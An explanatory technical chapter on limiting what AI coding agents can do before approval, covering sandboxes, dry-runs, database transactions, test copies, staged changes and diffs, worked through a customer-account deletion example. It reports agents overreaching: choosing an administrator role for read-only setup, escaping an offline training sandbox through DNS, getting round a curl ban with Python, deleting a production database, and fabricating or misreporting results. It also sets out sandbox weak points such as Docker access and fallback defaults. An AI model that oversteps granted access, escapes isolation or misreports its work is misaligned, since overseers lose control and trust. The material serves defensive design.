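Disclosures and actions on other systems are still possible. One easily missed leak is the transcript of each session that Claude Code saves on the user's computer, which includes file contents and command output. Anthropic explains that these transcripts are unencrypted and that Claude Code keeps them for 30 days by default. If the agent lists the 41,200 accounts with names and addresses, the employee's laptop will hold a copy of that list. A narrower login, with access to dates and balances but not names, would keep most of the personal data out of the transcript.

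Someone other than the agent should create the read-only login. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude was setting up read-only access to billing and chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The auto mode classifier blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

Anthropic describes this only briefly, in an announcement promoting auto mode, and doesn't explain why Claude chose that role. Using a broad role is often the quickest way to get past an access error, and human engineers do it too. But an agent that can grant permissions can undo a read-only limit while trying to set one up. In the customer database example, an administrator should create the login, then check on a test table that it can't delete data.

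### An isolated copy with a restricted network

The strongest layer is an environment that holds only a copy of what the agent needs and no credentials for the real system. The developer supplies the code, some test data and a list of internet addresses that the agent may contact. The environment blocks changes outside the copy and connections to any other address. These limits apply to every program the agent starts, so the Python code that got around the rule against `curl` would fail too.

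Claude Code's sandbox restricts which folders shell commands can write to and which internet domains they can contact, but it doesn't itself make a copy. In auto mode, a sandboxed command starts with no network access. Claude has to name the hosts the command needs, and the classifier reviews them. Approval opens those hosts for that command only.

Anthropic leaves Claude Code's sandbox off by default. Even when a user turns it on, two other defaults let commands run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands anyway, and the agent can also ask to run a particular command outside the sandbox. An administrator who wants a firm limit has to change both of these defaults.

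An agent can still send data to any site on the approved list. If that list includes a public code-sharing site, the agent may be able to publish a file there. One of Anthropic's sample configurations also gives sandboxed commands access to Docker, a program that runs software in separate containers. Those commands could escape the sandbox, because a command that controls Docker can usually start a container with access to the rest of the machine.

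Network restrictions can also have unintended gaps. On 20 September 2026, an agent that should have been offline during an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot through a weakness in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. (The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.) The incident is a good reason to keep real customer records and live passwords out of the copy, so that an agent that gets out has little to leak or misuse.

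### When the limits are too tight

Limits that block every write also block useful checks. An agent in plan mode can draft the script for deleting inactive accounts, but it may not be able to run the tests that would reveal a mistake in it. Snowflake's plan mode forbids builds and installations, and its documentation recommends running tests in Agent mode, where the agent can also edit files and run any SQL statement. Continue's plan mode has no terminal, and Gemini CLI's has none by default. The data owner could therefore receive a well-researched plan with a script that nobody has run.

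Users who find limits frustrating may switch them off. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that fatigue with permission prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

Anthropic published these figures to support its case for automatic review in place of prompts, and they need careful reading. Clicking "don't ask again" can be a sensible decision about a harmless command, so the 62 per cent includes people who haven't abandoned the limits. The figures also cover reactions to prompts in general, so they don't show how many users were trying to run tests. The 25 per cent is more worrying because it includes people who have turned off nearly every check before the agent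 starts work. If one of them switches to plan mode in a terminal, Claude Code won't block edits.

An isolated copy eases the conflict because the agent can run almost anything inside it without affecting the real system. For the customer database, the company could build a small test database of invented customers, with and without open orders. The agent would never hold a login that could delete a real account, but it could run the deletion script on the test database, see which accounts disappear, fix any mistakes and try again before Monday without asking anyone.

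Shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox run without prompts by default, so users are much less tempted to use the bypass mode. But in plan mode, when the classifier isn't reviewing commands, Claude Code asks the user to approve any command outside the read-only set, even in the sandbox. A user who wants the agent to run tests overnight is therefore better off using an ordinary mode in a well-isolated copy of the project than plan mode on the real one.

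Someone has to build the copy and keep it up to date, and tests that depend on an outside service will fail unless the developer provides a stand-in or allows the connection. Version control makes code so easy to copy that working in a copy is a sensible default. A test database takes more effort. A company that deletes inactive accounts once every few years might reasonably settle for a read-only login and have an engineer test the script. If it deletes them every month, a test database would soon be worth the effort.

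## Dry-runs and simulations

A test database of invented customers can show whether the deletion script works, but not what it would do to the company's real records. For that, the agent needs a dry-run, but software makers use the term for very different things. One dry-run may only confirm that a login has permission to delete a record, while another deletes the record and then restores it. If the data owner reads "dry-run successful", she can't tell which of these happened unless the agent names the method.

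The table below orders the common methods by how much of the real action they carry out, starting with the least.

| Method | What really happens | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking permissions and syntax | The system checks the request and stops | Usually the same as the action itself |
| Computing a plan | A program compares records and lists the changes it would make | Read access |
| Server-side dry-run | The real server processes the request but doesn't save the result | Usually the same as the action itself |
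| Cancelled transaction | The database makes the change, then undoes it | The same as the action itself |
| Run on a recent copy | The change happens in full, but only in the copy | Write access to the copy |

An agent can also ask a model to predict the result, which carries out none of the action.

### Checking permissions and syntax

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a `DryRun` parameter on many of its operations. On EC2, its service for renting virtual servers, the parameter checks only permissions. For example, an agent can check whether it is allowed to shut down a server permanently by sending the usual shutdown request with `DryRun` added, which leaves the server running. According to AWS's *Identity-based policies for Amazon EC2*, AWS returns `DryRunOperation` if the agent's login has the permission and `UnauthorizedOperation` if it doesn't.

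The reply contains nothing about the server itself, which might be running the company's checkout page, so a successful check is no evidence that the shutdown is a good idea. The check is still worth doing before an approved change, because a missing permission could stop the work halfway through. Changes to permissions can take several minutes to spread through AWS, so Amazon recommends waiting five minutes before testing them.

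Dry-runs in other AWS services check more. AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run* explains that the dry-run for Kinesis, which carries streams of data between applications, also checks the request's parameters and whether the target exists. But it doesn't check permission to use an encrypted stream's encryption key, so a request can pass the dry-run and then fail when the agent sends it for real.

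Kinesis has had this option only since September 2026. Before that, customers often tested their permissions with a request designed to fail, such as a record larger than the service would accept. AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature* (2026) warns that if AWS ever raised the size limit, the test would write an unintended record into the live stream, and every application reading the stream would receive it. An agent might well improvise the same trick on a system that has no dry-run option, but it shouldn't, because the request is real and could succeed.

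A successful dry-run can also look like a failure. Kinesis returns HTTP status 400, the code for a bad request, and an exception whose name means the request would have succeeded. An agent that tries to work around errors might resend the request without the `DryRun` parameter, which would carry out the action. The harness can prevent this misunderstanding by translating the response into plain words before the model receives it.

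Dry-runs also use resources. According to AWS's *Testing your permissions*, KMS, its service for managing encryption keys, charges for a dry-run as for any other request and counts it towards the same usage limit. An agent that runs thousands of checks overnight could therefore slow down the live application. AWS also logs every KMS call, including dry-runs, so a company can check its agent's claim that it ran only dry-runs.

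### Computing a plan

Terraform, a tool from the software company HashiCorp, manages servers, networks and databases from text files that describe how they should be set up. Its `terraform plan` command previews the effect of a change to those files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first reads the current condition of the objects it manages and updates its record of them, known as the state. It then compares the text files with the state and lists the objects it would create, change or delete.

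This preview can catch destructive changes that look harmless in the text file. Cloud providers don't allow some settings to change on an existing object, so a one-word edit can make Terraform delete a database server and create an empty one in its place. The plan would list the deletion of the original server.

Two options can make the plan less reliable. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform skips the first step and works from its recorded state alone. HashiCorp warns that this can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan, because Terraform ignores any changes made outside it. With `-target`, the plan covers only the chosen objects and whatever they depend on. An agent that presents such a plan as a preview of the whole change would mislead the reviewer, even if every line were accurate.

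A full, fresh plan has gaps too. Terraform doesn't ask the cloud provider to make the changes, so a name that is already taken or an exhausted quota may only come to light during the real run. The plan shows that a database server will disappear, but not how many customers' records are on it. It can also go out of date, since a colleague may change the system after the agent makes the plan. HashiCorp therefore recommends checking the final plan again before applying it. (Terraform can save a plan for later execution, though the file may contain passwords in plain text.)

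Planning also runs code. Terraform communicates with each cloud service through plug-in programs called providers. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* notes that Terraform needs to install them before it can make a plan. Providers run on the agent's machine and normally use its cloud credentials. A configuration can also include an "external" data source, which names a program for Terraform to run when it needs a value, often during planning. That program is only supposed to look something up, but Terraform doesn't prevent it from deleting a file or sending a password to a stranger.

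This is a serious problem if the agent reviews changes from outside contributors, because it may run a contributor's code before anyone has approved it when it uses `terraform plan` to see what the change would do. The company should run such plans in an isolated environment, with read-only credentials and only the providers it has already vetted. Terraform also locks its state by default while it plans, so a colleague may have to wait before applying a different change.

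The closest thing to a plan for the customer database is the count of 41,200 accounts, which leaves out anything else the database would delete as a result.

### Using the real server without saving the result

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across a group of machines. Users send requests to a central server, which stores a description of what should be running. The Kubernetes documentation describes a dry-run in which the server processes a request as usual but stores nothing. It checks the sender's authorisation, fills in default values and merges the change with the existing description. It also runs the admission controllers, which are programs that can alter a request or reject it, for example because it would exceed a department's quota. The server then returns the description it would have stored.

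The agent has to choose the right kind of dry-run. *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for Kubernetes' dry-run feature, distinguishes a server dry-run from a client dry-run, in which the command-line tool just prints the object it would have sent. Only a server dry-run would show that a company rule forbids the change.

Admission controllers can have side effects. The built-in quota controller deducts from the available quota as it checks a request, so Kubernetes' developers had to make it recognise dry-runs. Companies can also add webhooks, which are their own programs that the server contacts over the network during these checks. If a webhook that would run has side effects and can't suppress them, Kubernetes rejects the dry-run. But Kubernetes relies on the webhook's configuration to determine whether it has side effects, and the configuration, like the hints on MCP tools, can be wrong.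 A webhook wrongly declared to have no side effects could open a support ticket or send a message during every dry-run.

The larger gap is that a dry-run doesn't test what happens after storage. In Kubernetes, controllers respond to each newly saved object by doing the work it requires, such as starting programs or deleting disks. A dry-run saves no object, so the controllers have nothing to respond to. The documentation for Knative, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, warns that no programs start and that nothing contacts external systems. A service can therefore pass a dry-run even if its software doesn't exist at the address given.

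Deletions are even harder to preview. When someone deletes an object, other programs may first clean up whatever belongs to it, in any order. A dry-run doesn't start that clean-up, so a successful result doesn't show what else would disappear.

### Dry-runs that need write access

Kubernetes requires the same authorisation for a dry-run as for the real change, and EC2 checks for the same permission. This conflicts with the advice to give the agent a read-only login. An agent that can preview a deletion this way can also perform it by leaving out the dry-run parameter.

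One solution is to have a person or a small trusted program run the preview, so the agent never gets the more powerful login. The program holds the login, adds the dry-run parameter to whatever the agent submits, and returns the result.

In Kubernetes, an administrator could also enforce the limit on the server. The server marks dry-run requests when it sends them to a webhook, so a webhook could reject every change from the agent's account that isn't marked as a dry-run. The administrator should set the server to refuse changes if the webhook is unavailable, because otherwise an outage would remove the limit.

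### Cancelling a database transaction

A transaction is a group of database statements that take effect together or not at all. To preview a deletion, the agent opens a transaction, deletes the accounts, inspects the result and cancels:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM accounts
  WHERE last_used < now() - interval '24 months';
SELECT count(*) FROM invoices;
ROLLBACK;
```

The database really performs the deletion, including any triggers, which are small programs that run automatically when a row changes. Comparing the invoice counts from before and after the deletion shows whether it also removed invoices. Other users still see the accounts because PostgreSQL doesn't show them changes from an unfinished transaction, but they can't update those accounts until the transaction ends.

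For more detail, the agent can put `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` in front of the deletion, inside the same transaction. The output includes the time spent in each trigger. PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* manual page warns that the measurement can make a statement take significantly longer than usual, so the timings are only a rough guide.

Cancelling a test doesn't undo everything. Apart from messages already sent to other systems, the most familiar exception is the sequence, a counter that many databases use to number new rows. PostgreSQL doesn't take back a number once a transaction has taken it, so a cancelled test can leave a gap. If a trigger resets a counter with `setval`, other users see the new value immediately, and the rollback doesn't restore the old one. A gap in log entries hardly matters, but an accountant may want an explanation for a missing invoice number.

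A cancelled transaction also skips the steps that run only at the end of a successful one. Database designers can postpone some consistency checks until that point, so a deletion may appear to work in the test and fail in the real run. PostgreSQL also holds back notifications to other programs until a transaction succeeds, which makes the test safer but prevents it from showing how those programs would respond.

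An agent that tests the deletion of 41,200 accounts inside a transaction may actually delete them if its database tool opens a new connection for each call. When the agent sends `BEGIN`, `DELETE` and `ROLLBACK` as separate calls, the transaction ends with the first connection, the deletion takes permanent effect in the second, and the `ROLLBACK` has nothing to cancel. Sending all the statements in a single call avoids the problem, as long as the script doesn't contain a `COMMIT`, which would make the deletion permanent.

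A test deletion on a live database therefore still needs approval, even if the agent cancels it afterwards. *Queries and performance*, a lesson from an online course for developers, recommends running such tests only on test data. The agent in the example couldn't run one on the live database anyway, because its login there is read-only.

### Running the change on a recent copy

The agent can let the deletion take full effect on a copy of the database. In PostgreSQL, `pg_dump` can make the copy by writing the database's contents to a file, which `pg_restore` then loads into another database. Copying customer records requires permission, which the company should arrange in advance. In the example, the data owner agreed months ago that the database team could restore each Friday's backup to an isolated server, mask the names and addresses, and let agents run tests there. The agent has a login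 that can delete records only on that server.

The database team has to disconnect the copy from outside systems before the agent starts. A restored database may contain scheduled jobs, stored passwords and the addresses of other systems. If the copy could still reach the company's mail service, deleting a copied account might send a real customer a farewell message.

On Saturday morning the agent counts the rows in every table, opens a transaction, runs its script and counts again. The accounts table has lost 41,200 rows, as expected, but the invoices table has lost 118,000, even though the script doesn't mention invoices. The agent reads the table definitions and finds that a developer years ago set the database to delete a customer's invoices along with the account.

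The agent rolls the transaction back and looks at the invoices the deletion would have removed. Of the 41,200 accounts, 1,900 have at least one unpaid invoice. The earlier check for open orders couldn't have found them all, since a customer can receive an order, never pay for it and never come back. Deleting these accounts would have destroyed the company's record of what the customers owe. The law may also require the company to keep paid invoices for years.

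The agent then revises its proposal to exclude the 1,900 accounts, which leaves 39,300 accounts with 109,000 invoices, and adds a step that copies those invoices to an archive before the deletion. It runs the new script on the copy, this time to completion so that the postponed checks run too, and then confirms that the archive contains all 109,000 invoices. The data owner still has to decide. She may want to deal with the 1,900 accounts differently, and the archive would be another store of customer records that needs her approval.

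The agent could have found the same figures with two read-only queries on the live database, but only if it had known that deleting an account also deletes its invoices. The run on the copy revealed this without anyone having to suspect it, because the agent counted the rows in every table. If it had counted only the accounts, it would have seen the number it expected and missed the invoices.

A run on a copy has its own blind spots:

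- **Newer data:** The copy contains nothing from after Friday's backup. A customer may have logged in on Saturday, or an invoice may have become overdue.
- **Other systems:** The isolation that protects customers also hides effects elsewhere. If the company's mailing-list supplier removes a contact whenever an account disappears, the test won't show it.
- **Load and timing:** Nobody else is using the copy. A deletion that takes three minutes there could take much longer on a busy database, and hold up customers while it runs.

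The agent can reduce the first gap by repeating its read-only counts on the live database shortly before the decision. It can ask whoever runs the connected systems about the second. Deleting the accounts in small batches would limit the effect of the third but wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

### Asking a model to predict the result

Some actions have no dry-run mode and can't practically be tried on a copy of the system. For example, an agent that has to press "Confirm" on a supplier's website can't press it to see what happens and then restore the supplier's database. It can instead ask a language model to describe the page that would probably follow each option, then choose the option with the best predicted outcome. Developers also use language models to simulate tools during testing. The model receives the agent's tool call and writes a plausible response, so the developer can see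 how the agent behaves before building the real tool.

Prediction is quick and doesn't disturb the system, provided the model provider is allowed to see the data. But the result depends on the information the model has about the system, and a plausible answer can be wrong. For example, when a script tries to delete an account, a PostgreSQL database can delete the account's invoices too, keep them with the customer field left blank, or refuse to delete the account. A model given only the deletion script can't determine which of these the company's developers chose. If it also has the table definitions, it can probably predict that the invoices will be deleted, but not that there are 118,000 of them, because that number exists only in the data.

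Using the same model as both agent and predictor adds another weakness. If the agent has misunderstood what "inactive" means in this database, the prediction will probably repeat the mistake. Testing the action on a copy of the database can expose the mistake, because the result shows what the action actually does, whatever the agent assumed.

The agent also has to keep predictions apart from observations. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs and classed an agent's assertion of a result it hadn't observed as fabrication. Wrong decisions and fabrications accounted for most of the original faults. The faults entered at a median of 18 per cent of the way through a run, and a median of another 67 per cent of the run passed before the failure became visible. The study didn't examine agents that simulate results on purpose, but a prediction that loses its label in the agent's notes would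 become a fabrication, and every later step could build on it. A harness can reduce the risk by storing predictions in a separate field that the agent can't cite as evidence.

A company can measure how accurate the model's predictions are on its own systems. Before each run on a copy, the agent writes down what it expects, including how many rows each table will lose, and the harness compares this with the result. After a few dozen runs, the company will know how often the model is right about routine changes. That record would be weaker evidence about unusual changes, where surprises are most likely and most harmful. Until the company has such a record, predictions are best used to decide what to test. For example, if the agent predicts that a change might also delete invoices, it can check the invoices table.

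### What a dry-run report must say

The data owner needs to know how far she can rely on a result, so the report should state the method, the time, the data used and what the test didn't exercise. "Dry-run" isn't specific enough for the method, and the report should mention any options that narrowed the test, such as `-target` in Terraform. The time of the run and the age of the data need separate entries, since a test on Saturday may use Friday's records. For the customer database, the report could look like this:

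| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | Revised script run to completion on a restored, isolated copy |
| Time of run | Saturday, 10:00 |
| Data used | Backup from Friday, 23:00, with names and addresses masked |
| Result | 109,000 invoices archived; 39,300 accounts and their invoices deleted |
| Left out of the proposal | 1,900 accounts with an unpaid invoice |
| Not exercised | Changes since Friday, 23:00; the mailing-list supplier and other connected systems; speed with customers using the database; the login that would run the real deletion |

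The data owner uses the last row to see what to ask about, though agents may be tempted to keep it short because a long one makes the work look unfinished. If she knows that the mailing-list supplier bills the company for every removed contact, she can raise this before 39,300 contacts are removed.

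## Diffs and changes prepared but not released

A staged change is complete but sits on a copy, on a branch or in a holding area where it can't yet take effect. The reviewer can therefore examine the change itself, whereas a dry-run gives her a prediction of what an action would do, and somebody still has to carry out the action afterwards. For example, if she approves a draft email, the customer receives the exact words she read.

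A finished copy only counts as a staged change if someone can release it. In the customer database example, the isolated copy already contains the completed deletion, but the company can't replace the live database with Friday's copy without losing the weekend's orders. The run on the copy is therefore only a prediction of what the deletion would do to the live database. The agent can instead stage the deletion script and the list of accounts it will apply to.

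### Places where a change can wait

In Git, the most common version-control system, programmers usually prepare changes on a branch, which is a separate line of versions. The agent saves its edits on the branch and opens a pull request, and the shared code stays the same until someone merges the branch into it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in this arrangement. The agent may hold the credential for merging while a person reviews the diff somewhere else, so the agent can merge without that person's approval. The paper proposes giving the credential only to a separate program, which checks for a recorded approval before it merges.

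Git also tracks only the files in one project. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports that described actual harm or a working attack, 42 per cent involved something outside the project folder, such as system files, personal documents or passwords. A pull request would show none of this, and it also leaves out files that Git is set to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones.

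Copying everything the agent can reach would cover these files, but full copies take up a lot of space. Copy-on-write avoids most of the duplication. The sandbox in *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) lets all copies share the original files and makes a private copy of a file only when an agent first writes to it. *Aegis OS* (2026) uses the same technique to let coding agents edit files without a confirmation prompt for each change. Zhong and colleagues built a similar system, YoloFS, which covers every file the agent can access on the machine. The agent can't release its own changes, because YoloFS accepts the release command only from the user.

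A drafts folder is enough for a single email if the agent's tool can save drafts but not send them. A scheduled email doesn't count as a draft, because it goes out unless somebody stops it. For other requests to outside systems, developers can build an outbox, a queue that holds each request until someone releases it. In *Mnemosyne* (2026), the system lists a queued notification as staged and records it as done only after observing the result of the call that sends it. Without this distinction, an agent might report that it has told a customer something when the message is still in the queue.

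*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested an outbox with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because an earlier step had failed. The outbox stopped all 500 and delivered another 500 valid ones. But when the researchers deliberately mislabeled the emails so that the system didn't treat them as irreversible, 300 of the 500 invalid ones went out. An outbox therefore has the same weakness as the hints on MCP tools, because both depend on somebody labeling each tool correctly.

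### Cordon: checking the whole task before release

Harm can also come from several steps that each look reasonable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that happen to contain an API key (a password for software), summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for a Slack channel. Every step belongs to the job, but the key may have passed from the logs through the summary into the message.

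Cordon is a research prototype that holds back an agent's changes during a task and checks them together. It sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon applies the change to a private view of the files, called shadow state. The agent sees its own edits when it reads the files again, but the real files don't change. Outgoing messages and requests go into an outbox, where each entry records the destination, the content, whether anyone has approved it, and a key that keeps Cordon from sending it twice.

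Cordon also records which earlier results each step drew on, so it can trace the Slack message back to the logs. Before releasing anything, it checks the whole record against a set of rules. One rule forbids any chain of steps from a secret to an unauthorised destination, even if the secret's exact text no longer appears. Another prevents untrusted content, such as a downloaded web page, from justifying a change to a sensitive file unless the checks specifically allow it. If a step needs a person's approval, that approval covers one action and one destination for a limited time.

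If the checks succeed, Cordon writes a manifest that lists the staged files, deletions and waiting messages. It copies the files into the real workspace only if they still match the manifest, and releases the approved messages separately. If the checks fail, it discards the file changes and cancels the messages.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk. They also wrote imitations of the existing defences for comparison.

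| Setup | Stopped before the harm | Detected only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Imitations of existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

In one workflow, a clean-up command would have deleted many files inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox could have allowed this, since the command affected nothing outside the folder. Cordon blocked it because the number of staged deletions exceeded a limit.

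The perfect score shows that the mechanism works as designed, but it is weak evidence about harms that the designers didn't anticipate. The same researchers wrote the workflows, the rules and the imitations, and the five risks match what Cordon's rules look for. Cordon doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. On a subset of τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the agent scored 87.5 per cent without Cordon and 90 per cent with it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored 100 per cent both times.

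An average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon, 31.4 seconds with Cordon when every request was approved, and 23.6 seconds when risky requests were rejected. With Cordon, token use, a measure of how much text the model processes, fell by 24 to 28 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to Cordon cutting unsafe runs short, but the runs with every request approved used the fewest tokens, so something else probably contributed. The tests also used fixed approval policies, so they don't show whether people would make good decisions with Cordon's help.

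Cordon was better than Git at discarding a failed agent's work. It took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the task could resume in all 15 trials. Git's restore command left a median of 73 stray differences behind, and the task couldn't resume in any of its 15 trials.

Cordon can only hold back what passes through it. If a tool can't describe its effects, Cordon either blocks the tool or records that the effects are outside its control. The prototype copies the working folder before running a command, so commands start more slowly as the folder grows. Shadow state covers files and some configuration settings, so a company would still need another way to stage changes to a customer database.

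### Effects that can't be staged

Suppose the agent wants to ask the mailing-list supplier whether it charges for each removed contact. The email can wait in the outbox, but the agent won't get an answer until it is sent. Atomix gives the agent an automatic "queued" reply in such cases, and the agent can continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

An agent that misunderstands this reply could wait indefinitely. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for an answer. The harness should therefore state plainly that the message hasn't been sent. The agent can then ask for early approval of that one email, or list the supplier's charges as an open question.

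Bookings raise a similar problem, because an agent often needs a real confirmation before it can plan the next step. Atomix books a hotel immediately if it can cancel later. Mohammadi and colleagues designed the system to recover from technical failures, and this approach is sensible for that purpose. It doesn't work as a human gate, because the hotel has a real booking before anyone has approved the trip, and may charge a fee to cancel it.

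*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services should accept tentative changes that take effect only when the customer confirms them. Card payments already work roughly like this when a hotel places a hold on a guest's card and collects the money later. But the hold reduces what the guest can spend in the meantime, so even a tentative change can be a side effect that needs permission.

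An outbox also can't release several messages as a single step. If a change requires messages to two suppliers, the second message may fail after the first has gone out. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, only the receiving services could prevent this, and most don't support the shared commit procedure it would require. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which messages got through. A reviewer who approves several outgoing messages should therefore know the order in which they will be sent and what happens if the release stops partway.

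Staging doesn't help with reads either, because once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens a file in a protected location.

### How a diff is made

A diff of a staged change lists only the differences between the present state and the proposed one, so a reviewer can catch errors that are hard to see in the finished result. A reviewer who opens a table of 2.36 million customer accounts won't notice that 39,300 are missing, but a diff lists them as deletions.

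For code, a comparison program typically looks for the longest sequence of lines that both versions share in the same order, then marks the remaining lines as removed or added. An edited line appears twice, once in its old form and once in its new form. This is what the diff would look like if someone made a small mistake in the script for deleting inactive accounts:

```diff
 DELETE FROM accounts
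-  WHERE last_used < now() - interval '24 months';
+  WHERE last_used < now() - interval '24 days';
```

Infrastructure tools compare objects, such as servers and databases. Terraform puts a symbol beside each object in its plan: `+` if it will create the object, `~` if it will change it, `-` if it will destroy it and `-/+` if it will destroy and replace it. Below each object, it lists the affected settings with their old and new values.

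For data, a program matches rows in the old and new states by a key, such as the account number. A row found only in the old state is a deletion, and a row found only in the new state is an addition. If a row is in both, the program lists any fields that differ, with their old and new values. The key must stay the same, because otherwise an edited row looks like a deletion and an unrelated addition.

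Each type of diff has blind spots:

| Type | What it lists | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Lines removed and added | How the program will behave when it runs |
| Files | Files created, altered, moved or deleted | Files the agent only read, and anything it sent over the network |
| Infrastructure | Objects created, altered or destroyed, with their settings | The data stored in those objects |
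| Data | Rows added, altered or deleted, with values before and after | How other systems will react |
| Outgoing messages | Recipients and content | What the recipients will do |

### Correct diffs that mislead

The mistake in the deletion script changes only one word, from "months" to "days", but it would delete the account of every customer who hadn't logged in for three and a half weeks. The diff is accurate and easy to read, yet a reviewer who judges changes by their length could approve it in seconds. Running the script on a copy of the data and diffing the result would make the problem obvious, because the diff would show a very large number of deleted accounts.

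When an agent adds a software package to a project, the package manager automatically rewrites a "lock file" that records the exact version and often the download address of every package the project uses. The diff can run to thousands of lines, and a single altered address could bring in malicious code. GitHub hides the contents of files it recognises as generated until the reviewer asks to see them, which saves time but makes an altered address even easier to miss. It's safer to have a trusted program regenerate the file from the same inputs and check whether the two versions match.

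Some values don't exist until someone carries out the change. Terraform prints "known after apply" in place of these values, such as the network address that the cloud provider will assign to a new server. A reviewer can't check whether that address is on the company's list of permitted addresses.

The deletion script also contains an unknown value, because `now()` gives the time when the script runs. More customers will pass the 24-month limit between Saturday's test and Monday's decision, and the script would delete them even though they weren't in the diff. The agent can prevent this by replacing the time condition with a fixed list of account numbers.

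### Why a tool should compute the diff

An agent's account of its changes may be wrong if it is written from memory. In 25 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original fault was a fabrication. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of file damage. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account in another 11 per cent. People tend to report the worst incidents, so these figures don't measure how often agents misreport ordinary work. But they show that an agent's summary can be wrong after something has gone wrong, when the reviewer most needs it to be accurate.

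The YoloFS filesystem records every change as it happens, and a separate program compares the result with the original files. Zhong and colleagues showed the agent these changes after each command and tested whether it would notice damage. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did something destructive, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks without YoloFS, but noticed and reversed it in 8 when using YoloFS.

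In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script deleted the project's source folder, and the agent noticed but took the deletion for normal behaviour. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, though the experiment didn't test whether users would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and damage is much easier to spot in a list of five files than in one of 5,000.

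The harness, rather than the agent, should also choose which two states to compare and which diff options to use. Many diff programs can ignore certain folders or kinds of change, so an agent that chose an option badly could leave out something important.

The agent's explanation is still useful, because a diff doesn't contain the reasons for a change. In the customer database example, the diff shows 39,300 deleted accounts but not why 1,900 others are missing from the proposal. The agent can explain that those customers have unpaid invoices. It can also point out the lines it rates as riskiest. The explanation should appear beside the diff, marked as the agent's, and software should copy any numbers in it from the diff. If the explanation describes a small correction but the diff contains 600 deleted files, the mismatch is itself a reason to refuse the change.

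### The diff for the customer accounts

On Saturday afternoon, the agent runs the database team's comparison program on the isolated copy as it was before and after the deletion. A full list would have nearly 150,000 entries, far more than the data owner could read, so the program produces a summary with the details attached.

It begins with totals by group:

| Account last used | Accounts deleted | Invoices archived and deleted |
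|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 years ago | 14,600 | 52,300 |
| 3 to 5 years ago | 16,200 | 41,500 |
| More than 5 years ago | 8,500 | 15,200 |
| Total | 39,300 | 109,000 |

The program also compares the values in every remaining row and finds a change that the earlier row counts missed. The "referred by" field in the accounts table holds the account number of the customer who recommended the company. In 640 accounts that will stay open, the deletion empties this field because the recommending customer is on the list. For each one, the diff shows the old account number and the blank that replaces it. This may not matter, but the data owner will know whether anyone still uses the field.

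Unusual cases come next. Twelve of the accounts have more than 500 invoices each, so they may belong to former business customers. Another 85 have a last-used date of 1 January 1970, which many computer systems show when the stored value is zero. These customers may be active but have no date on record. The agent can't tell from the data, so it lists the 85 accounts separately and asks the data owner to decide.

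The program then picks 100 accounts at random, because the agent could favour examples that support its proposal. The names on the copy are masked, so the data owner looks up the sampled account numbers in the live database to check whether the customers seem inactive. If 3 per cent of the accounts on the list shared a problem, a sample of 100 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a problem that affects only 85 accounts, the chance falls to about 20 per cent, so the program searches for unusual cases separately.

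Finally, the diff includes the full list as a file, with one account number per line in ascending order. The revised script deletes only the accounts in this file. The program also calculates the file's fingerprint, a 64-character code that changes if anyone adds, removes or alters an account number. The company can later use the fingerprint to check that the deletion uses the list the data owner approved, but the fingerprint doesn't show whether that list is right.

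## Rollback plans made before approval

The diff shows the data owner what the deletion would change. She also needs to know what the company could do if she approved it and the list turned out to be wrong. A rollback plan gives tested instructions for restoring the earlier state and lists anything that can't be restored. The agent should prepare it before she decides, because some recovery methods work only if someone sets them up before the change.

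Backups alone are not a rollback plan. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (alexeyondata), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code deleted the servers and database behind his course platform, DataTalks.Club, in February 2026. The database held two and a half years of students' work, and its automated backups were lost with it.

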